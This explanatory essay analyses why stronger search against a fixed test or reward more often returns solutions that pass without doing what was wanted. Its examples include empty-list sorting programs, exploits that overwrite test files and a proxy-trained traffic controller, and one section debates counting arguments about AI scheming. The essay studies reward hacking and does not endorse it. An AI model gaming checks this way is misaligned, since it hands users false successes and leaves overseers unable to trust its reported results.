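# Why stronger search against a fixed checker lands more often in its gaps

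## Checkers, their gaps, and what "stronger search" can mean

Much of computing and machine learning relies on search. A procedure generates candidate solutions, an automatic test scores them, and the procedure keeps the ones that do well. The test substitutes for the judgment of the person who wanted the solution, since nobody can read ten thousand programs or grade a million answers. A common claim is that the harder a procedure searches for solutions the test accepts, the more often it returns one that passes but isn't what the person wanted. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "harder" means and what happens "more often".

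Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. She writes a test that runs each candidate on a few lists and accepts it if every output is in ascending order. A working sorter passes. So does a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. (This has happened: an automatic program-repair tool once "fixed" a buggy sorter in just this way.)

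Her test is a checker, a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores candidate solutions and stays fixed during the search. An intended solution does what the designer wanted, regardless of the checker's result. The gap is the set of unintended solutions that the checker accepts or scores highly, such as the empty-list program. The gap share is the fraction of accepted solutions that lie in the gap. If a search finds ten accepted programs and two of them return empty lists, the gap share is 20%.

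A better test can close the gap for sorting, but writing one takes more tries than one might guess. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018), a set of lecture notes on generating programs from a description of what they should do, goes through the attempts for the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. A test for order alone accepts [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. Adding that every output number must occur in the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Adding that every input number must occur in the output rules out the empty list but allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4], which has lost a 2 and gained a 4. The rule that works pairs each position in the output with its own position in the input. "At some level, this problem is unavoidable," Solar-Lezama concludes. Even the final rule closes the gap only for a programmer who cares about nothing but the output, because a sorter that takes a year to finish would still satisfy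 it.

Formal proof does not avoid the problem either. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met them. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, made two statements equivalent for every number x: that x is in the output, and that x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. If the output is empty, both statements are false for every x, so they are equivalent, and a model submitted the empty list with a valid proof. The file included a worked example that would have ruled out the empty list, but it was in a comment, which the proof checker ignores. When the team inspected a random sample of successes by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.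 A program can meet a faulty specification and still do the right thing, so the share of these successes that fall in a gap may be well below 24%.

The same limit holds for searches that learn from their failures. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a program, a verifier looks for an input on which it breaks the specification, and the learner's next program must handle that input correctly. This repeats until the verifier finds no such input. The loop can guarantee at most that the result satisfies the specification, because counterexamples only show violations of it. If the specification requires only that the output be ordered, the program that always returns an empty list has no counterexample, and the loop may stop there. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define success as finding any program that the specification permits,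 and expect that there will generally be several. In practice the guarantee can be weaker. The synthesizer described in *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) guarantees correctness only for inputs up to a chosen bound.

### Verdicts and scores

The in-order test returns pass or fail, while a graded checker returns a number. For example, the programmer could count how many neighbouring numbers in the output stand in the wrong order. Fewer would be better, and the empty list would get a perfect zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds both kinds of checker in the training of language models, where unit tests and answer checkers return a verdict and learned models return a graded score. Both kinds discard information, so a sound proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Once a program passes a pass/fail checker, a search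 has nothing further to gain, but a graded checker usually leaves room for a better score. A graded checker's gap also has no exact boundary until someone decides what counts as a high score.

Checkers make two kinds of error. Passing the empty-list program is a false accept, and failing a correct sorter because it ran slightly over a time limit is a false reject. Only false accepts make up the gap, but false rejects raise the gap share by removing good solutions from the accepted programs. In the earlier example, the ten accepted programs were eight sorters and two that return empty lists. If a tight time limit excludes half the sorters, two of the remaining six programs lie in the gap, and the share rises from 20% to 33% with no new false accepts.

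The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to ..." Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later, according to the short history in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The adage doesn't specify a mechanism, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the measure partly selects for the mismatch, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates outside the range where the correlation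 held. Extremal failures are harder to predict because behaviour can change sharply as the search scales up.

The simplest search against a graded checker is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from one source and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, for example, a model writes four sorting programs and the user gets the one that leaves the fewest numbers out of order. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even best-of-4 significantly increased how much people liked the outputs.

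Reinforcement learning changes the source itself. The source is a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions, and is now usually a trained model. After each batch of outputs, training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model produces an empty list early on and gets full marks for it, the next batch will probably contain more empty lists.

For tasks that no simple program can score, such as summarising an article, developers train a reward model. They train it on many pairs of outputs, each marked with the one that a person (or another model) preferred, and then use it to score new outputs. If the preferred summary in the training pairs was usually the longer one, the reward model may score summaries by their length.

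The score a learned checker gives is called the proxy score. The gold score measures the same output against a standard that represents what people actually wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word overoptimization for pushing the proxy score so far that the gold score gets worse. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on a reward by a route its designer did not intend, and the empty-list program is a small example of it.

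KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the one it started from, in nats (natural logarithms) or bits (logarithms to base 2). Suppose one program in eight passes the in-order test, and a search draws programs until one passes. The KL divergence of the search's output from the source's is then log 8, which is 3 bits or about 2.1 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. KL divergence measures only the amount of selection, so it is 3 bits in the example whether the passing programs sort or return nothing. Developers also use it to limit how far training moves a policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, still the most popular in 2026, which subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL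 divergence from a reference policy.

### Five ways to search harder

KL divergence does not put all searches on one scale of strength. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does, for both improvement and overoptimization. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. The term "search strength" therefore always needs a qualifier, and at least five are in use.

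| What grows | In the sorting example | What stays fixed besides the test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Draw 10,000 programs instead of 100 and keep all that pass | The source of the programs |
| Selection on the score | Keep the best 1 in 10,000 instead of the best 1 in 100 | The source of the programs |
| Length of training | Train the model against the test for 5,000 steps instead of 500 | The model at the start |
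| Size of the search space | Allow programs that can open files as well as handle lists | The search procedure |
| Ability of the searcher | Give the job to a model that writes better code | The number of attempts |

Best-of-n raises the first two together, which is one reason people treat them as the same thing. Under a pass/fail checker they no longer rise together, because 10,000 draws produce more passing programs than 100 do, but the checker can't rank them. Longer training differs from both because the checker's earlier verdicts have shaped the source of the later candidates.

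The size of the search space can matter even when nobody searches harder. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) ran a counterexample-guided tool on one problem with a series of grammars, which are rules for the expressions the tool may build. The tool needed 19 rounds of proposal and counterexample with the narrowest grammar that sufficed, and 88 with the broadest. They attribute this to richer grammars containing more "spurious" candidates, which fit all the examples so far but violate the specification. The verifier in their set-up caught all of these, but a checker made of the examples alone would have let them through.

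The searcher's ability is the hardest of the five to reason about without experiments. A model that writes better code is better at sorting and also better at noticing that an empty list will pass, and the definitions don't settle which gain is larger. Gao and colleagues varied ability separately by changing the size of the policy while holding the reward model's size constant. Such separation is rare outside the laboratory. A new generation of models is often more able, has trained for longer and comes with more tools than the last, so a comparison between generations usually changes several rows of the table at once.

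### Three strengths of the claim

For each piece of evidence, we therefore need to state which kind of search grew and which quantity changed. As with the kind of search, people use the same sentence to make claims about different quantities.

The weakest claim is that stronger search finds more gap solutions in total. Say 1,000 candidate programs yield eight working sorters and two empty-list programs. Then 10,000 candidates from the same source should yield about 80 and 20. That is ten times as many gap solutions, but they still make up about 20% of the accepted programs. The increase matters a lot if the programmer deploys everything that passes and one bad program can do serious damage, but it hardly matters if she picks a single accepted program at random.

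A stronger claim is that the gap share rises, so that passing the test becomes weaker evidence of a good solution. This can happen even as the user does better overall. For example, a weak model might solve ten of 100 sorting tasks properly and pass no others, while a stronger model solves sixty properly and passes another twenty with programs that return empty lists. The gap share rises from zero to 25%, but the user has fifty more working programs. She is worse off only if each undetected empty-list program does more harm than two and a half working ones do good.

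The strongest claim is that the true value of the result falls. If a third model solved forty of the tasks properly and passed the other sixty with empty lists, the user would be worse off than with the second model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful, as in this example. With learned reward models, the true objective can improve early in training and then get worse, as RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes. Whether such a run supports the claim therefore depends on which two moments one compares.

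## The argument from numbers and the argument from cost

The usual case for the claim rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it comes in two versions. The argument from numbers is that there are more ways to pass a test than ways to do what its designer wanted:

1. The checker accepts some solutions that are not intended.
2. The search learns nothing about a candidate except the checker's result.
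3. Among the solutions the checker accepts, those in the gap outnumber the intended ones.
4. The search is as likely to land on any one accepted solution as on any other.
5. Therefore the search will usually return a solution from the gap.

The argument from cost is that cheating tends to take less work:

1. The checker accepts some solutions that are not intended.
2. The search learns nothing about a candidate except the checker's result.
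3. The cheapest solution in the gap costs less than the cheapest intended one.
4. The search reaches cheaper solutions sooner, and stops when one passes.
5. Therefore the search will return a solution from the gap.

"Cost" can mean program length, computing time or anything else that makes a candidate turn up later.

Both conclusions are about how large the gap share is, but the claim is that the share rises as the search gets stronger. A search could return gap solutions nine times in ten at every strength. That would be a problem for the designer, but it wouldn't support the claim. The argument needs another premise about what changes as the search gets stronger, and that premise is false for the simplest kind of search.

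### Blind sampling

A blind sampler draws candidates independently from a source that never changes. Let a be the chance that a single draw is an intended solution that passes, and b the chance that it is a gap solution. Then

gap share = b / (a + b)

In the earlier example of eight working sorters and two empty-list programs among 1,000 candidates, a = 0.008 and b = 0.002. The expected numbers in n draws are n × a and n × b, so their ratio doesn't depend on n.

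Many searches don't keep everything that passes. They draw until one candidate passes and return that one. The chance that draw number k is the first to pass, and lies in the gap, is (1 − a − b)^(k−1) × b. Adding this up over n draws gives

chance of returning a gap solution = b / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n]

The chance of returning an intended solution is the same expression with *a* instead of *b* in the numerator. The bracket, which is the chance that at least one draw has passed, appears in both expressions, so their ratio doesn't depend on the number of draws. In the sorting example, one draw returns an empty-list program 0.2% of the time and a working sorter 0.8%. A hundred draws raise these chances to 13% and 51%, and a thousand draws to 20% and 80%.

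For one task and a pass/fail checker, then, more draws make the search more likely to end with a gap solution, but they don't change the gap share, so the simplest form of the claim fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong. With imperfect tests, accuracy therefore has a ceiling that no amount of computing power can raise.

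### Hard tasks finish last

Real searches usually cover many tasks, and that is enough to change the gap share. Suppose that on an easy task each draw has a 0.5 chance of producing a working program and a 0.01 chance of producing a program in the gap. On a hard task the chances are 0.0005 and 0.005. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 tasks of each kind if the search stops on each task once a program passes.

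| Draws allowed per task | Working programs | Gap programs | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 984 | 68 | 6% |
| 100 | 1,019 | 405 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1,071 | 925 | 46% |
| Unlimited | 1,071 | 929 | 46% |

The gap share stays at 2% on easy tasks and 91% on hard tasks, and only the mix of tasks changes. Nearly all the early passes come from easy tasks, which then drop out, so the extra draws go to hard tasks. Raising the limit from 10 draws to 1,000 yields 87 more working programs and 857 more gap programs. The higher limit is worthwhile only if an undetected gap program does less than about a tenth as much harm as a working program does good.

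The result depends on the stopping rule. If the search kept every program that passed, it would continue to find hundreds of working programs on the easy tasks, and the overall share would stay at 3%.

Stroebl and colleagues model the same effect using easy and hard tasks. They set the model's values from the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on a collection of short programming problems. In the model, 42% of tasks are hard. A draw is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one, and the tests let through a quarter of wrong programs. Among tasks whose first draw is rejected, 83% are hard, and among those whose first two draws are rejected, 97% are. The gap share rises from 16% at one draw to 28% with unlimited draws.

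The model gives a reason to expect the overall gap share to rise with more draws. If the tests let through the same fraction of wrong programs on every task, the tasks where most programs are wrong will have the largest gap shares, and those tasks are also the slowest to finish. But the rise isn't guaranteed. If the tests for the hard tasks in the table had no gaps, unlimited draws would lower the overall share from 2% to 1%.

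### Larger spaces and cheaper solutions

A larger search space can raise the gap share on the same task. Suppose a small language for handling lists contains 1,000 programs, of which eight sort properly and two pass the test by returning empty lists. The programmer then allows programs to open files, which adds 9,000 programs, including 12 new sorters and 48 that pass by other means, such as overwriting the test. Blind sampling now has a gap share of 50 in 70, or 71%, up from 20%. The share rises whenever the gap share is higher among the newly accepted solutions than among the old ones. That seems plausible for many extensions, because a gap solution has to satisfy only what the test checks. File access, for example, helps little with sorting a list but offers several new ways to pass.

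Cost matters when a search tries programs in order of length, because the search then returns the shortest one that passes. If the checker tests only whether the output is in order, that is probably the program that returns an empty list. On any one task, the gap share for such a search is either 0% or 100%, and a bigger budget doesn't change the result once a program has passed.

Chance can also favor shorter programs. If a source writes programs by choosing bits at random, each extra bit in a program halves its chance of appearing. A gap program ten bits shorter than the shortest sorter will therefore turn up about 1,000 times as often. Gap solutions that take little effort also turn up in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers in training, cites a study in which 88% of the wrong answers that a pass/fail judge accepted were empty.

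### Reinforcement

Reinforcement learning changes the source as it goes, so the gap share on a single task no longer has to stay constant. The cleanest way to see this is the multiplicative-weights update. Each step multiplies the probability of every behaviour by the exponential of its average reward, times a step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that a training method called natural policy gradient amounts to exactly this rule. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the logarithmic form, in which the rescaling subtracts the same constant from the log-probability of every behaviour. When we compare two behaviours, the constant drops out:

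change in log-odds of exploit over honest work = step size × (exploit's pass rate − honest pass rate)

Suppose a model cheats in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and works honestly in the rest. The exploit passes 95% of the time, and honest work passes 30% of the time because the task is hard. The log-odds of cheating start at about −6.9 and rise by 0.65 with each step of size one, so the exploit becomes more common than honest work after about 11 steps. It accounts for 2.5% of attempts after five steps, 40% after ten and 99.8% after twenty. If honest work passes 90% of the time, the log-odds rise by only 0.05 per step, and the exploit takes about 138 steps to become more common. If honest work passes more than 95% of the time, the exploit gets rarer with every step.

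So longer training can raise the gap share where more draws could not, provided the exploit passes more often than honest work does. The numbers also depend on several idealisations.

The exploit can grow only if it already occurs at least occasionally, because the update multiplies probabilities and a behaviour that starts at zero stays there. How fast it grows also depends on the algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a plain policy gradient the change in log-odds has an extra factor p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's current probability, and this factor is tiny when the exploit is rare. In the example with a 30% honest pass rate, overtaking would take about 1,560 steps of size one instead of 11.

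The calculation also holds the honest pass rate fixed, although training is meant to raise it. Rad and colleagues studied checkers that make random errors, and found that the outcome depends only on whether the checker accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. If it does, the errors slow training, but the incorrect solutions still disappear. By that result, a checker that passes every correct program and 95% of incorrect ones should still produce a model that writes correct programs.

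The two results differ because one assumes that training selects individual programs and the other assumes that it selects general habits. Honest work with a 30% pass rate is a mixture of correct programs, which pass, and failed attempts, which don't. If training can make the correct programs themselves more likely, it favors them over the exploit, because they pass 100% of the time and the exploit passes 95% of the time. But a model usually trains on thousands of different tasks at once. If training reinforces a general habit, such as returning nothing, the relevant comparison is between that habit's pass rate and the 30% pass rate of honest effort as a whole.

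*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines this difference. In its experiments, the checker accepted the correct answer to each question and one chosen wrong answer. The experimenters varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the rate of false accepts fixed. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, so the number of errors alone is a poor guide to the damage. Some gap solutions involve no separate habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes wrong programs that pass weak tests and look like honest attempts, which a model of exploits competing with honest work describes poorly.

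### The objection to counting

The most serious criticism of the argument from numbers concerns its assumption that every accepted solution is equally likely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this assumption in the case of neural networks, where training is the search and the training score is the checker. They respond to an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument, which the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report, is that a schemer can have almost any goal and still score well, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

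Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that learns the real pattern in its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely fits the data can give any output on other inputs. There are more networks of the second kind, so by the same reasoning training should almost never produce a network that generalizes.

They do this count for a real experiment, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 get all 992 examples right, and only one of them is addition. The fraction of them that get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way generalize. The count also implies that larger networks should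 generalize worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalize better.

Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training misses these bad solutions, even though many of them are close to the networks it finds.

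Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour one of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a probability of 50%. If we apply it to the angles at which a tumbling die could come to rest, dice should often end up balanced on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that a count without a justified measure is no evidence about what training will produce.

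### Replies

The main reply is that the parody should count network settings instead of functions, because training picks settings and many settings can produce the same function. In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes argue that simple functions have many more implementations than complicated ones, because a simple function takes few bits to specify and leaves the rest free to vary. On this view, counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", as Byrnes puts it, and neither implies that networks should fail to generalize.

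We can check this roughly on the addition example. Consider all programs that are exactly 100,000 bits long, and suppose that specifying addition takes 500 bits. The other 99,500 bits can be anything, so about 2^99,500 of the programs add. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. That leaves at most about 86,000 bits free, so there are at most about 2^86,000 such programs. By this count, the adders outnumber the memorizers by a factor of at least about 2^13,500.

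The same count doesn't make the gap disappear, however. Some programs add correctly except on one pair of numbers that nobody tested. Each of these programs is rare, because it takes extra bits to name the pair and its wrong answer. But there are about as many of them as those bits can name, so the two effects cancel. Only the bits for the instruction to make an exception still count against them. If that instruction takes ten bits, there is roughly one such program for every thousand that always add correctly. A weaker test would leave room for larger deviations that take fewer bits to specify.

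Belrose and Pope anticipated an appeal to simplicity and parodied that too. In their parody, an overfitting network could compute something trivial, such as a constant, on every input outside its training data, which would be simpler than addition. I don't think this parody works as well, because the network would still have to store the 992 memorized answers, which take 14,000 bits. Their other point is harder to answer. "Simplicity" has many meanings, and if it means a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then calling an outcome simple just means that it is likely. Byrnes himself notes that the choice of measure matters. A measure based on program length leaves out running time, whereas deception would score worse on a measure based on speed, because it takes extra computation.

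An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on the essay brings up, shows why raw counts mislead. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the new episodes, so going by raw counts, we would expect the agent to have learned one of them. The argument from cost explains the result better, because going right was an easy-to-learn alternative to the intended behaviour and a few examples were enough to exclude it.

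### The measure the argument needs

The dispute is easier to settle once we ask where the probabilities come from, because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

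For a search, the relevant probabilities are those of the search itself. The formula b / (a + b) already uses them, because a and b are the chances that this particular source produces each kind of solution. The premise should therefore be that the actual search puts more probability on the gap than on the intended solutions. A raw count is a fair estimate of this for a program that tries random edits or picks uniformly from a list, and [some search spaces are small enough to count](#). It is a poor estimate for a language model, which has learned from human code and produces some programs far more often than others. For a language model, we can instead draw a few thousand solutions and inspect the ones that pass.

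Counting has more influence where nobody can draw samples, as with the goals of future AI systems, though people disagree about how much evidence it provides even there. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that a count should give us some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works. It gives the example of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of them would produce legs, but evolution produces legs all the time because it doesn't choose sequences at random.

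In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the argument from numbers without relying on blind sampling. Their agent picks the attainable outcome that scores highest on a proxy for its designer's preferences. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others, and that one outcome in a million is attainable, with circumstances determining which. For the agent to reach a safe outcome even half the time, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. That is only about 290 kilobytes, but the minimum rises to about 290 gigabytes if one outcome in a trillion is attainable.

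The result depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other, so the proxy can't generalize. Belrose and Pope accuse counting arguments of ignoring generalization. Marklund and colleagues recognise the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups. They argue that the required information would often still be enormous, but that depends on the number of groups, which the theorem doesn't determine.

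Belrose and Pope accept that a strong search finds gaps. Their essay imagines a hospital system that asks a language model for N operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect the system to pick plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. More selection on the score leads the system to this gap solution. But they disagree with the further step of concluding that the search will find a schemer.

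### When the intended solution is cheaper

The argument from cost favours the designer whenever honest work takes fewer bits than an exploit. Adding tests can make this true for exploits that memorize answers. Each stored sum in the addition example takes about 14 bits, so if a program that adds takes 500 bits, storing the answers takes fewer bits only up to about 35 tests. Other exploits take the same number of bits however many tests there are. The empty-list program would still pass a test that checks only the order if a thousand more lists were added, but a single check on the length of the output would stop it.

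How hard a solution is to find also depends on the searcher and the language it writes in. In a language with a built-in sorting function, a working sorter is only a few characters longer than a program that returns nothing. A model that has learned from thousands of sorting programs may find it easier to write another one than to look for a hole in the test.

Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the gap share, depending on whether it reduces the effort needed for honest solutions or for exploits. Suppose there are 100 tasks whose honest solutions take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of effort, and one exploit, such as overwriting the test file, that works on all of them and takes slightly more than 50. A searcher that always takes the route requiring the least effort and can spend 50 units per task solves 50 tasks honestly and fails the rest. With 51 units, it also passes the other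 50 by using the exploit, and the gap share rises from zero to 50%.

If a more able searcher needs half as much effort for honest work but the same effort for the exploit, honest work takes less effort than the exploit on all 100 tasks, and the gap share falls back to zero. If it needs half as much effort for both, the share stays at 50%. If only the exploit gets easier, the share rises, and a searcher that can overwrite the test file for less than one unit of effort has no reason to solve any of the tasks.

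## Proofs that imperfect checkers have gaps and that larger search spaces contain more of them

The arguments from numbers and from effort both depend on the checker accepting some unintended solutions. The in-order test does, because the empty-list program passes it. It is less obvious that every imperfect checker accepts such solutions, or that a larger search space must contain more of them. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, but the proofs are mostly about which solutions exist and much less about which ones a search will find.

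### Scores that are safe to raise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to raise a proxy score that differs from the true reward, the score that would capture exactly what the designer wants. They call the proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward.

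Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can be random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

Suppose a model writes one program per request. With probability s the program sorts correctly, with probability e it returns an empty list, and otherwise it fails the in-order test. The expected proxy score is s + e, and the expected true reward is s. At s = 0.50 and e = 0.10, the proxy score is 0.60. Changing the model to s = 0.45 and e = 0.20 raises the proxy score to 0.65 but lowers the true reward to 0.45, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair.

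To see why this is hard to avoid, plot each policy as a point, with s on one axis and e on the other. All the policies with a given proxy score lie on a straight line, and so do all the policies with a given true reward. If the two lines through a policy cross, they divide the surrounding points into four wedges, and moving into one of these raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward. That wedge disappears only if the lines coincide and both scores rise in the same direction, which makes the proxy equivalent. (If they rise in opposite directions, every gain in the proxy is a loss in true reward.)

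The same reasoning works for tasks with many steps. A policy's expected reward is then the sum, over every state and action, of the reward for that pair multiplied by how often the policy visits it. This sum is again linear, now in the visit counts, and flat surfaces replace the lines. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains a region with volume, meaning one where a designer could adjust every action probability independently.

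The set of policies whose proxy scores are within any fixed distance of the best also contains such a region, so a designer can't avoid the problem by ignoring the low-scoring policies that a good search would never settle on. The set of nearly deterministic policies contains one too.

The theorem doesn't fully cover large neural networks. A language model can receive far more distinct texts than it has adjustable parameters, so the policies it can represent have zero volume in the space of all possible policies. The theorem gives no answer for such sets, and Skalse and colleagues describe one that allows an interesting unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. A network's proxy is still likely to be hackable, because that requires only one setting of the parameters at which some small change raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

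### Exceptions for finite sets

The result changes if only finitely many policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms together. Omitting rooms is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

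The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If it cleans each room with probability 0.5, the proxy score is 1.0 and the true reward is 1.5. If the attic's probability then rises to 0.6 and the kitchen's falls to 0.3, the proxy score rises to 1.1 but the true reward falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the altered reward ranks policies as the true reward does, except that it treats some unequal policies as equal, so a search that moves to a policy with a higher altered reward can't lower the true reward.

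*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition, implicit in the original proof, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and the tie is trivial. The correction is minor, since realistic sets of policies easily meet the condition.

The existence of a safe proxy does not mean that the proxy a designer already has is safe. Skalse and colleagues enumerated the policy rankings in a tiny environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the reward trivial.

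### Hackable scores that nobody hacks

A checker can have a gap without being hackable. Among single programs, with no randomness, the in-order test is unhackable because it never rejects a program that sorts, so it never scores a bad program above a good one. It still has a gap, and a search can easily return the empty-list program. Replacing a program that crashes with the empty-list program raises the score and leaves the true reward at zero, which the definition of unhackable allows. A pass/fail checker is hackable over single programs only if it makes both a false accept and a false reject.

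A hackable score may also never cause trouble, and Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition leaves out how a search moves through the policies, because they wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on poorly understood training methods. It also counts scores that are too low for good policies, as well as scores that are too high for bad ones. A dishwashing robot's reward is therefore hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, though no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The size of the loss doesn't matter either, so losing a millionth of the true reward counts as much as losing all of it.

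Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive, because almost every realistic proxy fails it. Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

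In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short travel times as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The same model can count as hacking under one definition but not the other. Suppose a model that sorts 50% of the time drops to 45% as its proxy score rises. This meets Skalse and colleagues' condition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares the result with the base model. If the base model sorted only 20% of the time, 45% is still a large improvement and doesn't count as hacking.

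Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last column shows results from training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
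| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model with a learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone ended below the base policy in all five environments. Several of them came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the result doesn't show how often proxies fail in general. The last column is also somewhat optimistic, since it uses the best penalty strength tried, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess.

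The penalty comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation between the two scores under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

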